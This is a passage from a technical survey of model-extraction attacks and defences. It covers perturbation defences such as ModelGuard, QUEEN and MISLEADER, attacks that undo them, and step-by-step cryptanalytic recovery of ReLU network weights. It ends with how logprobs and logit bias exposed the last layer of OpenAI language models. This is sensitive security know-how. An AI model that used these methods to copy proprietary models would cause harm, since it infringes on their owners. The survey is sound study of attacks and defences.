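- **A switch.** Familiar inputs get the victim's scores and unfamiliar ones get the misinformation. Near τ, the service blends the two.

On a dataset of 17 kinds of flower, surrogates reached 14.3% accuracy against Adaptive Misinformation and 63.6% against Prediction Poisoning. The victim's accuracy was about 91% under both defences. Kariyappa and Qureshi reported that honest customers lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy, but the loss depends on the threshold. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) tested the defence at several strengths on a CIFAR-10 image classifier, and the strongest setting cut the victim's accuracy from 91.6% to 85.1%.

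An average also does not show that the loss falls on customers with blurred or unusual photographs, who cannot know that the provider has deliberately given them a wrong answer. An attacker with photographs from the right domain still receives mostly unaltered answers, a weakness this defence shares with the filter by Atli and colleagues.

### Undoing the perturbation

An attacker who knows how a defence alters the scores can try to reverse the changes. D-DAE, an attack that Yanjiao Chen and colleagues published in 2023, does this with two kinds of network. The first identifies which defence the provider is using. The second, the restorer, estimates the true scores from the altered ones.

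To train the restorer, the attacker needs pairs of true and altered scores, which the provider never supplies. The attacker therefore trains small "shadow" models on public data, records their scores, and applies the same defence to those scores to produce the pairs. The attacker then queries the victim, runs its answers through the restorer, and trains the surrogate on the restored scores.

Tang and colleagues tested this with 20 shadow models and a million pairs. They told the attacker which defence was in use, so it did not have to recognise it. They also built a stronger attack, Partial Bayes, in which the attacker makes a table of possible true scores and what the defence turns each one into, then averages the true scores that could have produced the answer it received. If the table is complete, this average is the guess with the lowest expected squared error.

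The table below gives the accuracy of surrogates trained to copy a classifier of 200 bird species. The classifier itself was 82.2% accurate (81.2% with Adaptive Misinformation). The attackers sent it 50,000 ordinary photographs. "Unprocessed" means that the attacker trained on the answers without modifying them.

| Defence | Unprocessed | Top label only | D-DAE | Partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
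| None | 71.3% | 49.1% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 49.9% | 49.1% | 60.9% | 71.2% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 52.1% | 27.3% | 39.1% | 71.6% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 63.3% | 49.1% | 46.1% | 66.3% |
| Returning only labels | 49.1% | 49.1% | 48.9% | 33.8% |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 49.1% | 23.1% | 67.7% |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 49.1% | 45.5% | 55.6% |

D-DAE recovered about half of the accuracy that surrogates had lost to Prediction Poisoning. On a dataset of 256 everyday objects it recovered most of the loss, raising the surrogate's accuracy from 66.2% to 80.2%, compared with 83.0% with no defence. Against Adaptive Misinformation on a dataset of birds, it lowered the surrogate's accuracy.

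The severe results in the Partial Bayes column overstate what a real attacker could do. To keep the attack's table small, Tang and colleagues filled it with random scores drawn from around the victim's true answers, which a real attacker would not have. They argue that the attacker still does not know which true answer belongs to which image, and that they spread the random scores widely. Even so, the column is better read as a stress test than as evidence that a real attacker could steal the model. This matters most for Adaptive Misinformation, whose reported failure depends entirely on this attack.

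If a defence never changes the top label, the attacker can discard the scores and train on the labels, which are the same as the undefended victim's. With 200 bird species, this gives a surrogate with 49.1% accuracy, however the provider alters the scores. With only ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, it gives 83.5%, compared with 87.3% for a surrogate trained on the true scores, so defences of this kind can do little to protect such a model.

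### ModelGuard: a bound on recovering the scores

Both variants of Tang and colleagues' ModelGuard keep the top label and limit the ℓ1 distance to a budget ε. ModelGuard-W assumes that the attacker will use the altered scores more or less as they are, and finds the most harmful alteration within the budget. In the table, it did very well against such attackers but badly against Partial Bayes.

ModelGuard-S instead gives many different inputs the same scores, so that nobody can tell what the true scores were. For each label it keeps an ordered list of scores. For each new answer, the service returns the first entry on the list within distance ε of that answer. If there is none, it adds the new answer to the end of the list and returns it unchanged.

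Suppose ε is 0.5 and the list holds (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). An answer of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is at distance 0.2 from that entry, so the customer receives the listed scores. An answer of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is at distance 0.6, so it is added as the second entry. If (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) comes next, the service returns the first entry, although the second is closer. Because the service takes the first match, the same input always gets the same answer. If answers changed as the list grew, an attacker could repeat queries and learn from the changes. An attacker can also repeat queries to defeat fresh random noise, since averaging the answers cancels it out.

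The theorem behind ModelGuard-S concerns an attacker who makes N queries to a model with C classes. Let Y be the true scores, Ŷ the scores the service returns, and Ỹ the attacker's reconstruction of Y from Ŷ. Then

E‖Ỹ − Y‖² ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp(2h(Y | Ŷ) / NC)

The left side is the expected total squared error of the reconstruction. On the right, h(Y | Ŷ) is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the true scores remain once the attacker has seen the altered ones. The proof starts from the best guess, which is the average of all true scores compatible with the altered scores. The expected squared error of that guess is the remaining variance. A normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given variance, so a large remaining entropy implies a large variance and therefore a large error.

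The assumptions allow for a strong attacker who knows the defence and the victim's architecture, can send unlimited queries, and has ample computing power, but does not have the exact training data. Even so, the conclusion is much weaker than a guarantee against extraction.

A bound on the error in the scores does not bound the quality of the surrogate. If the true scores are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the attacker reconstructs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the squared error is 0.06 but the label is still correct. ModelGuard-S always preserves the correct label, and a surrogate can learn a great deal from labels.

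The theorem also covers only reconstructions that use the returned scores alone. A real attacker also has the images and can exploit the tendency of similar images to have similar true scores, which training a surrogate does automatically. To cover such attackers, the formula would have to use the uncertainty that remains after seeing both the returned scores and the images, which may be much smaller.

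Tang and colleagues do not prove that the entropy is large for ModelGuard-S, and taken literally the formula gives a bound of zero. This kind of entropy falls to minus infinity when one unknown number can be calculated exactly from the others, which is always possible here because the scores for each query add up to 1. Leaving one class out of the calculation fixes this problem, but ModelGuard-S also returns exact scores whenever it extends its list, and an attacker who is the only client can recognise those answers because they are new. Proving a meaningful bound would also require excluding these queries and showing how much uncertainty remains about the rest.

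A second result links errors in the scores to errors in the weights. If the loss changes smoothly with the weights, and the surrogate has the victim's architecture and reproduces the reconstructed scores, then its weights must be at least a certain distance from the victim's. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not meet the smoothness condition. The distance would also be a poor measure of whether the model was stolen, because two networks can have different weights and compute the same function, for example if they differ only by swapping two hidden units along with their connections.

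In practice, ModelGuard-S protects a model about as well as returning only labels. On the bird dataset, the best surrogate under any attack was 55.6% accurate against ModelGuard-S and 53.3% against labels alone. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 85.4% and 86.2%, and the best surrogate without any defence reached 87.9%. The information left in ModelGuard-S's scores can still help customers recognise unfamiliar inputs, which labels alone cannot do.

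### QUEEN: a limit on honest answers

*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines altered answers with query monitoring. The system places each query on a two-dimensional map of the victim model's internal features, where every class has a circular "sensitive" region around its centre. Each recorded query covers a small disc in that region. Once the discs cover more than a set share of the region, the system starts to sabotage its answers to new sensitive queries. It also distorts the scores for queries outside the region, without changing their top label.

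The sabotage is meant to reverse the surrogate's learning. With the usual training loss, the direction of a step depends on the difference s − y between the surrogate's current scores s and the answer y. If the provider returns ỹ = 2s − y instead, the difference becomes s − ỹ = −(s − y), and the surrogate moves in the opposite direction. For example, if s = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and y = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the provider returns (0.3, 0.4, 0.3).

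Chen and colleagues state this as their first theorem. The theorem gives exact reversal only if the provider knows s, but the provider never sees the surrogate, so QUEEN estimates s from its own shadow models. When the formula produces negative probabilities, QUEEN returns the valid scores closest in direction. The actual defence is therefore an approximation that the theorem does not cover. The theorem also does not cover an attacker who processes the answers before training.

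The second theorem is supposed to tell the provider how many sensitive queries it can answer honestly. For a tolerated error ε and a probability δ, the limit is

η̂ = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this allows 184 honest answers. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that a model's error rate on a large random sample is unlikely to be far from its true error rate. The proof gives a number of examples sufficient for a reliable estimate, but it does not show that an attacker with fewer examples must fail, which is what a defence needs.

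For the circle from the first section, with an error of 0.001 and the same δ, the provider could give about 1.8 million honest answers under the formula, but the binary search finds the boundary to that precision with 13 answers.

QUEEN's third theorem is ModelGuard's bound on recovering the scores. Chen and colleagues do not calculate the entropy that remains under QUEEN, so the theorem gives no numerical bound for QUEEN either.

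In the experiments, surrogates trained directly on QUEEN's answers reached 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. An attacker who kept only the top label reached 81.2%, and one who used Partial Bayes reached 84.2%, compared with 87.4% with no defence. The defence worked better on birds, where it reduced the best attack's accuracy from 80.8% to 70.2%. It also lowered the victim's own accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on birds. Chen and colleagues accept that QUEEN has limited effect once an attacker can restore the correct top label. They suggest tracking IP addresses to catch attackers who spread queries over several accounts.

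QUEEN compares its defence only with ModelGuard-W, which it describes as the better ModelGuard variant in most cases. Tang and colleagues had recommended ModelGuard-S against attackers who try to recover the scores, so the comparison does not show that QUEEN beats the stronger variant. It did confirm the weakness of ModelGuard-W, against which the Partial Bayes attack produced a bird classifier with 76.5% accuracy, close to the 80.8% without a defence.

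### MISLEADER: a model that is hard to learn from

In MISLEADER, the defence by Cheng and colleagues, the owner replaces the victim with new models instead of trying to recognise suspicious inputs. The new models are trained both to agree with the original on ordinary data and to give answers from which a simulated attacker learns badly. The simulated attacker queries them with cropped, rotated and recoloured versions of the training images. The service averages the scores of three models with different architectures, because surrogates were less accurate when their architecture differed from the victim's.

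Cheng and colleagues prove two theorems. The first concerns the score that the owner optimises, which rewards usefulness and penalises the simulated attacker's success. It bounds the difference between the best score on n training examples and the best score on the whole distribution. The difference shrinks as n grows and also depends on how flexible the models are. The theorem assumes that the loss has an upper limit and that the attacker's queries come from the same distribution as the owner's data.

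This statement concerns how well measurements on a sample carry over to new data, and it gives no minimum level of protection. It would also hold if the owner's only option were to leave the victim model undefended, in which case the sample would give a reliable estimate of how easily that model can be stolen.

The second theorem covers attackers who have no images and generate synthetic queries. It shows that the surrogate's loss on real inputs differs from its loss on the synthetic ones by at most 2ρL · W₁. The constants ρ and L limit how abruptly the loss and the models can change, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart the real and synthetic inputs are.

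Cheng and colleagues argue that their defence may make copying harder by pushing the synthetic inputs further from the real ones. That may happen, but the theorem does not imply it, because a larger W₁ allows a larger difference between the two losses but does not require one. A surrogate could still do equally well on both kinds of input.

The defence performed well in their tests. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who sent 20 million synthetic queries and used the scores got a surrogate with 40.7% accuracy, compared with 87.4% against the undefended model. The defence also slightly raised the service's own accuracy, from 94.9% to 95.5%, probably because averaging several models reduces errors. An attack using eight million queries and only labels still produced a surrogate with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 84.7% without the defence. Cheng and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to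 the defence for future work.

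## Recovering a network's exact weights

The defenders' theorems in the previous section do not limit how well an attacker can do. Attackers, however, have a theorem that guarantees success against neural networks with a single hidden layer. It shows that an attacker who chooses the inputs can calculate the weights without training a surrogate. Cryptographers have since extended the method to deeper networks and to services that return only labels, but those versions rely partly on heuristics.

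### Why the output is linear in pieces

A neural network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through an activation function. Most work on exact recovery assumes an activation called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With d inputs and one hidden layer of h neurons, the network computes

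f(x) = w₁ · max(A₁·x, 0) + … + wₕ · max(Aₕ·x, 0)

Here Aᵢ is the list of d weights going into neuron i, and wᵢ is the weight on its output. Most networks also add a constant to each sum, which this formula leaves out for simplicity.

Neuron i is active when Aᵢ·x is positive. It adds wᵢAᵢ·x to the output when active and nothing otherwise. The points where Aᵢ·x = 0 form a flat surface, and the h surfaces, one per neuron, divide the input space into regions. The same neurons are active throughout a region, so the output there is a linear function. Its gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each input, is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the active neurons. The gradient changes only where the input crosses a surface, and the change reveals the weights of the neuron that switched on or off.

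### The attack on one hidden layer

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, turned this observation into an algorithm with a proof. They were studying services that explain a decision by returning the gradient, which indicates the inputs that mattered most. An attacker can also estimate a gradient from ordinary outputs by changing one input at a time, so the method works without such explanations. It has three steps:

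1. The attacker picks a random straight line through the input space. Along this line the output forms a chain of straight segments, with a kink wherever the line crosses a neuron's surface. If the slope differs between two points, there is a kink between them, and binary search finds it.
2. The attacker subtracts the gradient just before the kink from the gradient just after it. All the other neurons contribute equally to both, so the difference is either wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ, depending on whether neuron i switched on or off.
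3. To settle the sign, the attacker finds an input x at which the sums of all the other neurons are zero, and queries both x and −x. Neuron i is active at only one of them, and the output there also shows whether wᵢ is positive or negative.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. Neuron 1 has weights (0.6, 0.8) and output weight 5, and neuron 2 has weights (0.8, −0.6) and output weight −10. Multiplying out gives

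f(x) = max(3x₁ + 4x₂, 0) − max(8x₁ − 6x₂, 0)

The attacker searches the line x = (t, 3) for t between −10 and 10. Two nearby outputs give the slope at a point. For example, f(0, 3) = 12 and f(0.01, 3) = 12.03, so the slope at t = 0 is 3. At t = −10 it is 0, so there is a kink between them. At t = −5 it is still 0 and at t = −2.5 it is 3, so the kink lies between those two points. Further halving closes in on t = −4, and a search of the rest of the line finds another kink at t = 2.25. The attacker then measures the gradient in each segment:

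| Part of the line | Active neurons | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| t < −4 | none | (0, 0) |
| −4 < t < 2.25 | 1 | (3, 4) |
| t > 2.25 | 1 and 2 | (−5, 10) |

The gradient changes by (3, 4) at t = −4 and by (−8, 6) at t = 2.25. These changes equal the weights up to sign. The change at t = 2.25 could come from −max(8x₁ − 6x₂, 0) switching on or from −max(−8x₁ + 6x₂, 0) switching off.

To find out which, the attacker needs an input at which 3x₁ + 4x₂ is zero, such as (4, −3). The outputs are f(4, −3) = −50 and f(−4, 3) = 0, so neuron 2 is active at (4, −3) and the correct term is −max(8x₁ − 6x₂, 0). For neuron 1, f(3, 4) = 25 and f(−3, −4) = 0, which gives max(3x₁ + 4x₂, 0) and completes the formula.

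The lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues contain a shorter sign test, which queries one input and checks whether the output is positive. It works when every output weight is positive, but it would give the wrong sign for neuron 2.

### Query count and assumptions

Finding all the kinks takes on the order of h log(h/c) slope measurements. The constant c describes how different the neurons are. If every Aᵢ is scaled to length 1, then Aᵢ·Aⱼ is at most 1 − c for any two neurons. Similar neurons produce kinks close together, so the attacker has to search at a finer resolution. But each halving of the search interval doubles the resolution, so making c 1,000 times smaller adds only about ten halvings per neuron.

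If the service returns only outputs, the attacker needs d + 1 of them to estimate each gradient. With d = 784 inputs and h = 32 hidden neurons, the line has 33 segments, so the gradients alone take 33 × 785 = 25,905 outputs. An attacker could not use many fewer, since the network has 25,120 weights and each output is a single number. For this setting, Milli and colleagues prove a bound of O(dh log(h/δ)) queries, where δ is the probability that the algorithm fails. The algorithm reports when it has failed.

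The proof makes three assumptions:

- Each Aᵢ has length 1. This excludes no networks, because the output weight can absorb any scaling.
- No two neurons have the same direction. If two did, a single neuron could replace them.
- The lists A₁ to Aₕ are linearly independent, so there are no more hidden neurons than inputs. This ensures that the attacker can find an input at which all the sums but one are zero.

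Vaikuntanathan and colleagues add that Chen, Klivans and Meka later showed that these assumptions are unnecessary. The result does not extend to every deeper network, because some deep ReLU networks compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient attacker can copy. Attacks on deeper networks therefore depend on properties that trained networks usually have.

### Extraction as cryptanalysis

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, argued that model extraction is a cryptanalysis problem. A block cipher combines a message with a secret key over many rounds, and attackers commonly try to work out the key by submitting chosen messages. In a neural network, the weights correspond to the key and the layers to the rounds. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, so Carlini and colleagues thought it would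 be very surprising if neural networks, which are designed for accuracy, withstood them too.

Their attack removes one layer at a time. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and treat the rest as a smaller network. This raises several difficulties that do not occur with one hidden layer:

- A line through the input space has kinks from every layer. The attacker calculates weights at each kink as if it came from the first layer. Kinks from the same first-layer neuron give the same answer repeatedly, while those from deeper layers give answers that do not match.
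- In deeper layers, about half of the preceding neurons output zero at any given kink, which hides the weights attached to them. The attacker has to group the kinks that belong to the same neuron and combine the partial results.
- Rounding errors grow with depth. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can be enough to prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by refining each layer's weights before moving on.
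- The signs are harder to determine. In the general case, the computing time grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

The table gives some of their results. Each network size lists the number of inputs, the number of neurons in each hidden layer, and the single output. The error is the largest difference between the copy's output and the original's on any permitted input.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest error |
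|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

Extracting the largest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, took less than an hour.

The attacker in these tests knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as inputs, and received raw outputs calculated with 64-bit precision. Carlini and colleagues expected later work to relax most of the attack's assumptions. The only one they considered fundamental was that the activation function is piecewise linear.

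### Recovering the signs in deep networks

Trying every combination of signs for a layer of 256 neurons would take 2²⁵⁶ attempts. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with methods whose computing time and number of queries grow only polynomially with the size of the network. The paper applied these methods to an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, and about 1.2 million parameters.

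Kurian and Aysu (2025) write in *Train to Defend* that this demonstration concerned the signs. They credit Hanna Foerster and colleagues with the first attack to combine all the steps, in 2024. Deep networks remained difficult to extract completely because some weights are almost impossible to observe. If a neuron in one layer is never active when a neuron in the next layer switches, no kink reveals the weight between them, although that weight may affect the output for other inputs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026) studied such weights in *Navigating the Deep* and presented an end-to-end attack on deep networks at Eurocrypt 2026.

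### Attacks that need only labels

All these attacks use the network's numerical output, so a provider could try to stop them by returning only labels. A label changes only at the boundary between two classes, but the boundary's shape also contains information about the weights. The boundary is flat inside a linear region and bends where it crosses a neuron's surface. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by binary search, follows the boundary until it bends, and measures its direction on both sides. Enough bends on the same neuron's surface determine that neuron's weights up to sign.

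*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack of this kind that can, in theory, produce an equivalent network. The attack took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters, but the time to recover the signs grew exponentially. Carlini and four colleagues published a polynomial-time method at Eurocrypt 2025. Their attacker walks along the boundary in two opposite directions from a bend, assuming that later layers react sooner on the side where the neuron is active.

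This rule of thumb needs 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron. On trained networks, Carlini's group tested it only with full access to the network's internal values. They later ran the whole attack using labels alone, but on an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Ito, Miura and Todo point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) that this network had specially constructed weights that made the signs much easier to find.

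Ito and colleagues' own method finds the signs without extra queries. A neuron influences the direction of the class boundary only when it is active, so they compare the neuron's recovered weights with the boundary's direction on each side of a bend. The difference is small at any one bend but becomes clear over about 50. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the comparison gave the correct sign for 506 of 510 neurons in layers two to five, and an algebraic check then corrected the remaining four. The walking method got 337 right from the same bends.

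With this method, Ito and colleagues extracted four trained networks using labels alone. The networks classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, and each had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The attack recovered every neuron except those that never or almost never became active. The copies gave the same labels as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs. However, these inputs were random noise rather than images, and a neuron that noise almost never activates might still matter for real digits.

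The attack used about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and 106 billion for each with six, although each network has only about 14,000 parameters. At 1,000 queries per second, a four-layer network would take two months and a six-layer network more than three years. Withholding the scores can therefore make exact recovery of a deep network impractical.

It is also unclear how well the method scales. One obstacle is neurons that are active for every input, since they never switch and so cause no bends. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, introduced a way to recover these neurons' weights in combination with those of the next layer.

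### A defence that makes neurons similar

A November 2025 press release from North Carolina State University, NC State's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, announced a method by Ashley Kurian and Aydin Aysu. It changes how the owner trains the model and leaves the service as it is. The defence adds a penalty to the training loss for differences between neurons in the same layer:

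new loss = usual loss + λ · Σ ‖Aᵢ − Aⱼ‖²

The sum runs over pairs of neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For two neurons with weights (0.5, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. The owner can apply the penalty to the first layer alone, since existing attacks must recover that layer before they can reach later ones.

The protection changed accuracy only slightly across seven digit classifiers, from a loss of 0.92 percentage points to a gain of 0.83. Kurian and Aysu then ran an existing attack on the protected networks for up to 48 hours, and it failed every time. Unprotected versions had taken between 14 minutes and four hours to extract, although the parameter counts listed beside those times match only the first layers.

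The paper also gives a theorem that bounds the probability of a random input falling between the surfaces of two neurons, where one is active and the other is not. Kurian and Aysu treat this as the attacker's probability of success. For one network with eight hidden layers, they calculate that the defence reduced this probability from 0.74 to 0.0017.

But an attacker can search by repeated halving instead of choosing inputs at random. Hitting a region that takes up 0.0017 of a line would take about 590 random attempts, while about ten halvings reach that resolution. In the theorem for one hidden layer, too, making neurons more similar increases the number of queries only logarithmically. Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that their defence "does not improve the theoretical security" and that the attack still takes polynomial time, but they claim that the defence makes the attack harder in practice.

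Their explanation of why it should do so is also doubtful. They argue that two neurons with the same weights switch together, so the attacker sees a mixture of them and calculates incorrect weights. But a mixture of identical neurons has the right proportions. Suppose two neurons both have weights (3, 4), with output weights of 1 and 2. The gradient then changes by (9, 12), which still gives the correct ratio of 3 to 4. One neuron with an output weight of 3 can replace both. The existing attack would still fail, because it keeps searching until it has found as many distinct neurons as the layer contains.

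A year after the announcement, Wu, Liu and colleagues investigated what had stopped the attack on neurons that are similar but not identical (*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, 2026). They tested six of the protected networks by making small changes to the input around each kink, in 1,571 directions. When the changes were about 0.00003 or smaller, two first-layer neurons never switched together, so the attacker could still measure each neuron separately.

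The problem arose later, when the attack grouped kinks by neuron. The original program decides whether two measurements come from the same neuron by rescaling them and counting how many weights agree. With 784 inputs, ten matching weights are enough, even if the other 774 differ. Similar neurons often pass this test by accident, and a single false match merges two groups. In the four protected networks for which Wu and colleagues report the groupings, every first-layer neuron ended up in an incorrect group.

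They fixed this by comparing all the weights at once. For example, dividing the measurements (2, 4, 6, 8) and (1, 2, 3, 9) by their first numbers gives (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 9), so a rule that requires three matching weights would merge them. The new rule finds the single factor that brings the second original list closest to the first, about 1.05, and measures the remaining difference. In this example the difference is 35% of the first list's Euclidean length, so the measurements cannot come from the same neuron. The rule also requires the neurons' constants to agree under the same factor.

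With this change, the attack recovered the weights of all first-layer neurons in all six networks, up to sign and scale, where it had previously recovered none. The largest relative error was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Wu and colleagues did not show whether similar neurons make the signs harder to recover, or extract a whole protected network. But the first layer was supposed to protect all the others. The 48-hour test had measured a weakness in one program's grouping rule, which the attackers fixed without any extra information from the victim.

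Another defence, rounding the outputs, hides the tiny differences that the original attack uses to calculate slopes. Wu and colleagues report that three MIT students got around it in a 2026 course project by measuring slopes over longer intervals.

### How far this is from language models

NC State's press release mentions ChatGPT as an example of the neural networks that companies sell and quotes Aysu as saying that cryptanalytic attacks "are already happening", but it gives no example of an attack on a commercial model. The paper states that nobody had yet demonstrated these attacks on large language models.

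The largest network mentioned above has 1.2 million parameters, while GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Depth is also an obstacle. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack the victim's gradients, internal activations and parameters, which a real attacker would not have. On their largest network, the attack still recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer when the activation was ReLU. It recovered 51 to 57 with Leaky ReLU, which outputs a small fraction of each negative input instead of zero.

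Researchers have made faster progress on new types of network. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends the attacks to a more complex activation function. *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends them to recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional image classifiers whose architecture the attacker does not know.

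Language models also use attention, a component that combines information from different positions in a text. Its output is a smooth function of its input, so an attacker has no kinks to search for. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that an attacker can efficiently recover the parameters of attention with a single "head" (models often run several of these units in parallel). With several heads, different parameters can produce the same outputs, so an attacker cannot tell from queries which parameters the owner's model uses.

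Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*, avoided this problem by recovering one standard representative of all the equivalent sets of parameters. Their polynomial-time attack shows that exact recovery can work even when an activation is not piecewise linear. Their test model had six heads and represented each token, or piece of text, by eight numbers, whereas GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers and uses 12,288 numbers per token.

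*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks on ReLU networks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple networks. It concludes that they do not apply to its larger image models, which use 16 bits. Language models also commonly run at 16 bits or fewer. A 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits, so a very small change to an input may not change the output.

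A chatbot's customers cannot make small numerical changes to its inputs, such as raising one by 0.01, because they send tokens from a fixed vocabulary. They also usually receive text instead of raw numbers. The model's last layer is more exposed because it produces the token scores that some services have returned to customers.

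## Recovering the last layer of commercial language models

In March 2024, two groups of researchers independently showed that customers of commercial language models could work out details of those models that the owners kept secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) recovered the entire last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used the same idea to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. Both attacks start at the output, so they need only ordinary text prompts, whereas the attacks on ReLU networks start at the first layer and need precise numerical inputs.

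### A tall matrix and a short vector

A language model generates one token at a time. The layers before the last one convert the text so far into a hidden vector h of d numbers. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the vector ℓ = Wh, which contains a raw score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

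The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden size d. One version of the LLaMA model, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, so each list of 32,000 logits depends on only 4,096 numbers.

For example, an attacker sends three prompts to a toy model with a five-token vocabulary and a hidden size of two. The attacker sees the logits in the last three columns, but not W or the hidden vectors.

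| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Prompt C, h = (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| cat | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| sat | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| ran | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | −4 |

In every row, C equals twice A minus B. Five unrelated numbers would almost never fit such a rule, but here every further prompt will also produce a column that combines A and B. The number of independent columns, or rank, is therefore two, which is the hidden size.

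The attacker can also use columns A and B to recover the layer. Side by side, they form a matrix of five rows and two columns, in which the row for "dog" is (3, 4) instead of (1, 1) as in W. This matrix equals WG, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors of A and B. The attacker cannot separate W from G, because a model with the last layer WG and the hidden vectors G⁻¹h would produce the same logits. Researchers call this result recovery up to a change of basis.

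With real models, rounding errors make every column look slightly independent. To estimate the hidden size, the attacker therefore calculates the singular values of the logit matrix, which measure how much the columns vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sharp drop. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models with up to 65 billion parameters. In five cases the estimate differed from the true size by at most one. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

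### Two interface features

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned full lists of logits, but an attacker could get almost the same information by combining two features. Some services returned log-probabilities (logprobs) for the few most likely tokens. They also offered logit bias, which lets a customer raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to keep the model from using a word. An attacker could raise the logits of a few tokens at a time to bring any part of the vocabulary into the returned list, then subtract the known bias.

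Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output, so this method reveals only the differences between them. That is enough for the rank calculation. OpenAI returned five logprobs per answer, and one had to serve as a reference, so each query revealed four logits.

Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole layer |
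|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. They also compared the recovered layers of ada and babbage with the real ones. After aligning the bases, they found a typical error per weight of 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models. The researchers then deleted the data.

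Finlayson and colleagues had no confirmation of their estimate. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and because about 500 corrupted answers would explain the difference. But babbage-002 and several LLaMA models do not follow that convention, so the true size may have been closer to the measured range.

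If the guess is right, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would give the last layer about 410 million weights. Finlayson and colleagues note that models of this width usually have about seven billion parameters, so the layer would be about 6% of the model. The last layer cannot produce text without the layers that calculate h, and the attack does not recover those layers because it relies on the last one being linear. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. They left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation, which copies a model's behaviour by training another model on its text.

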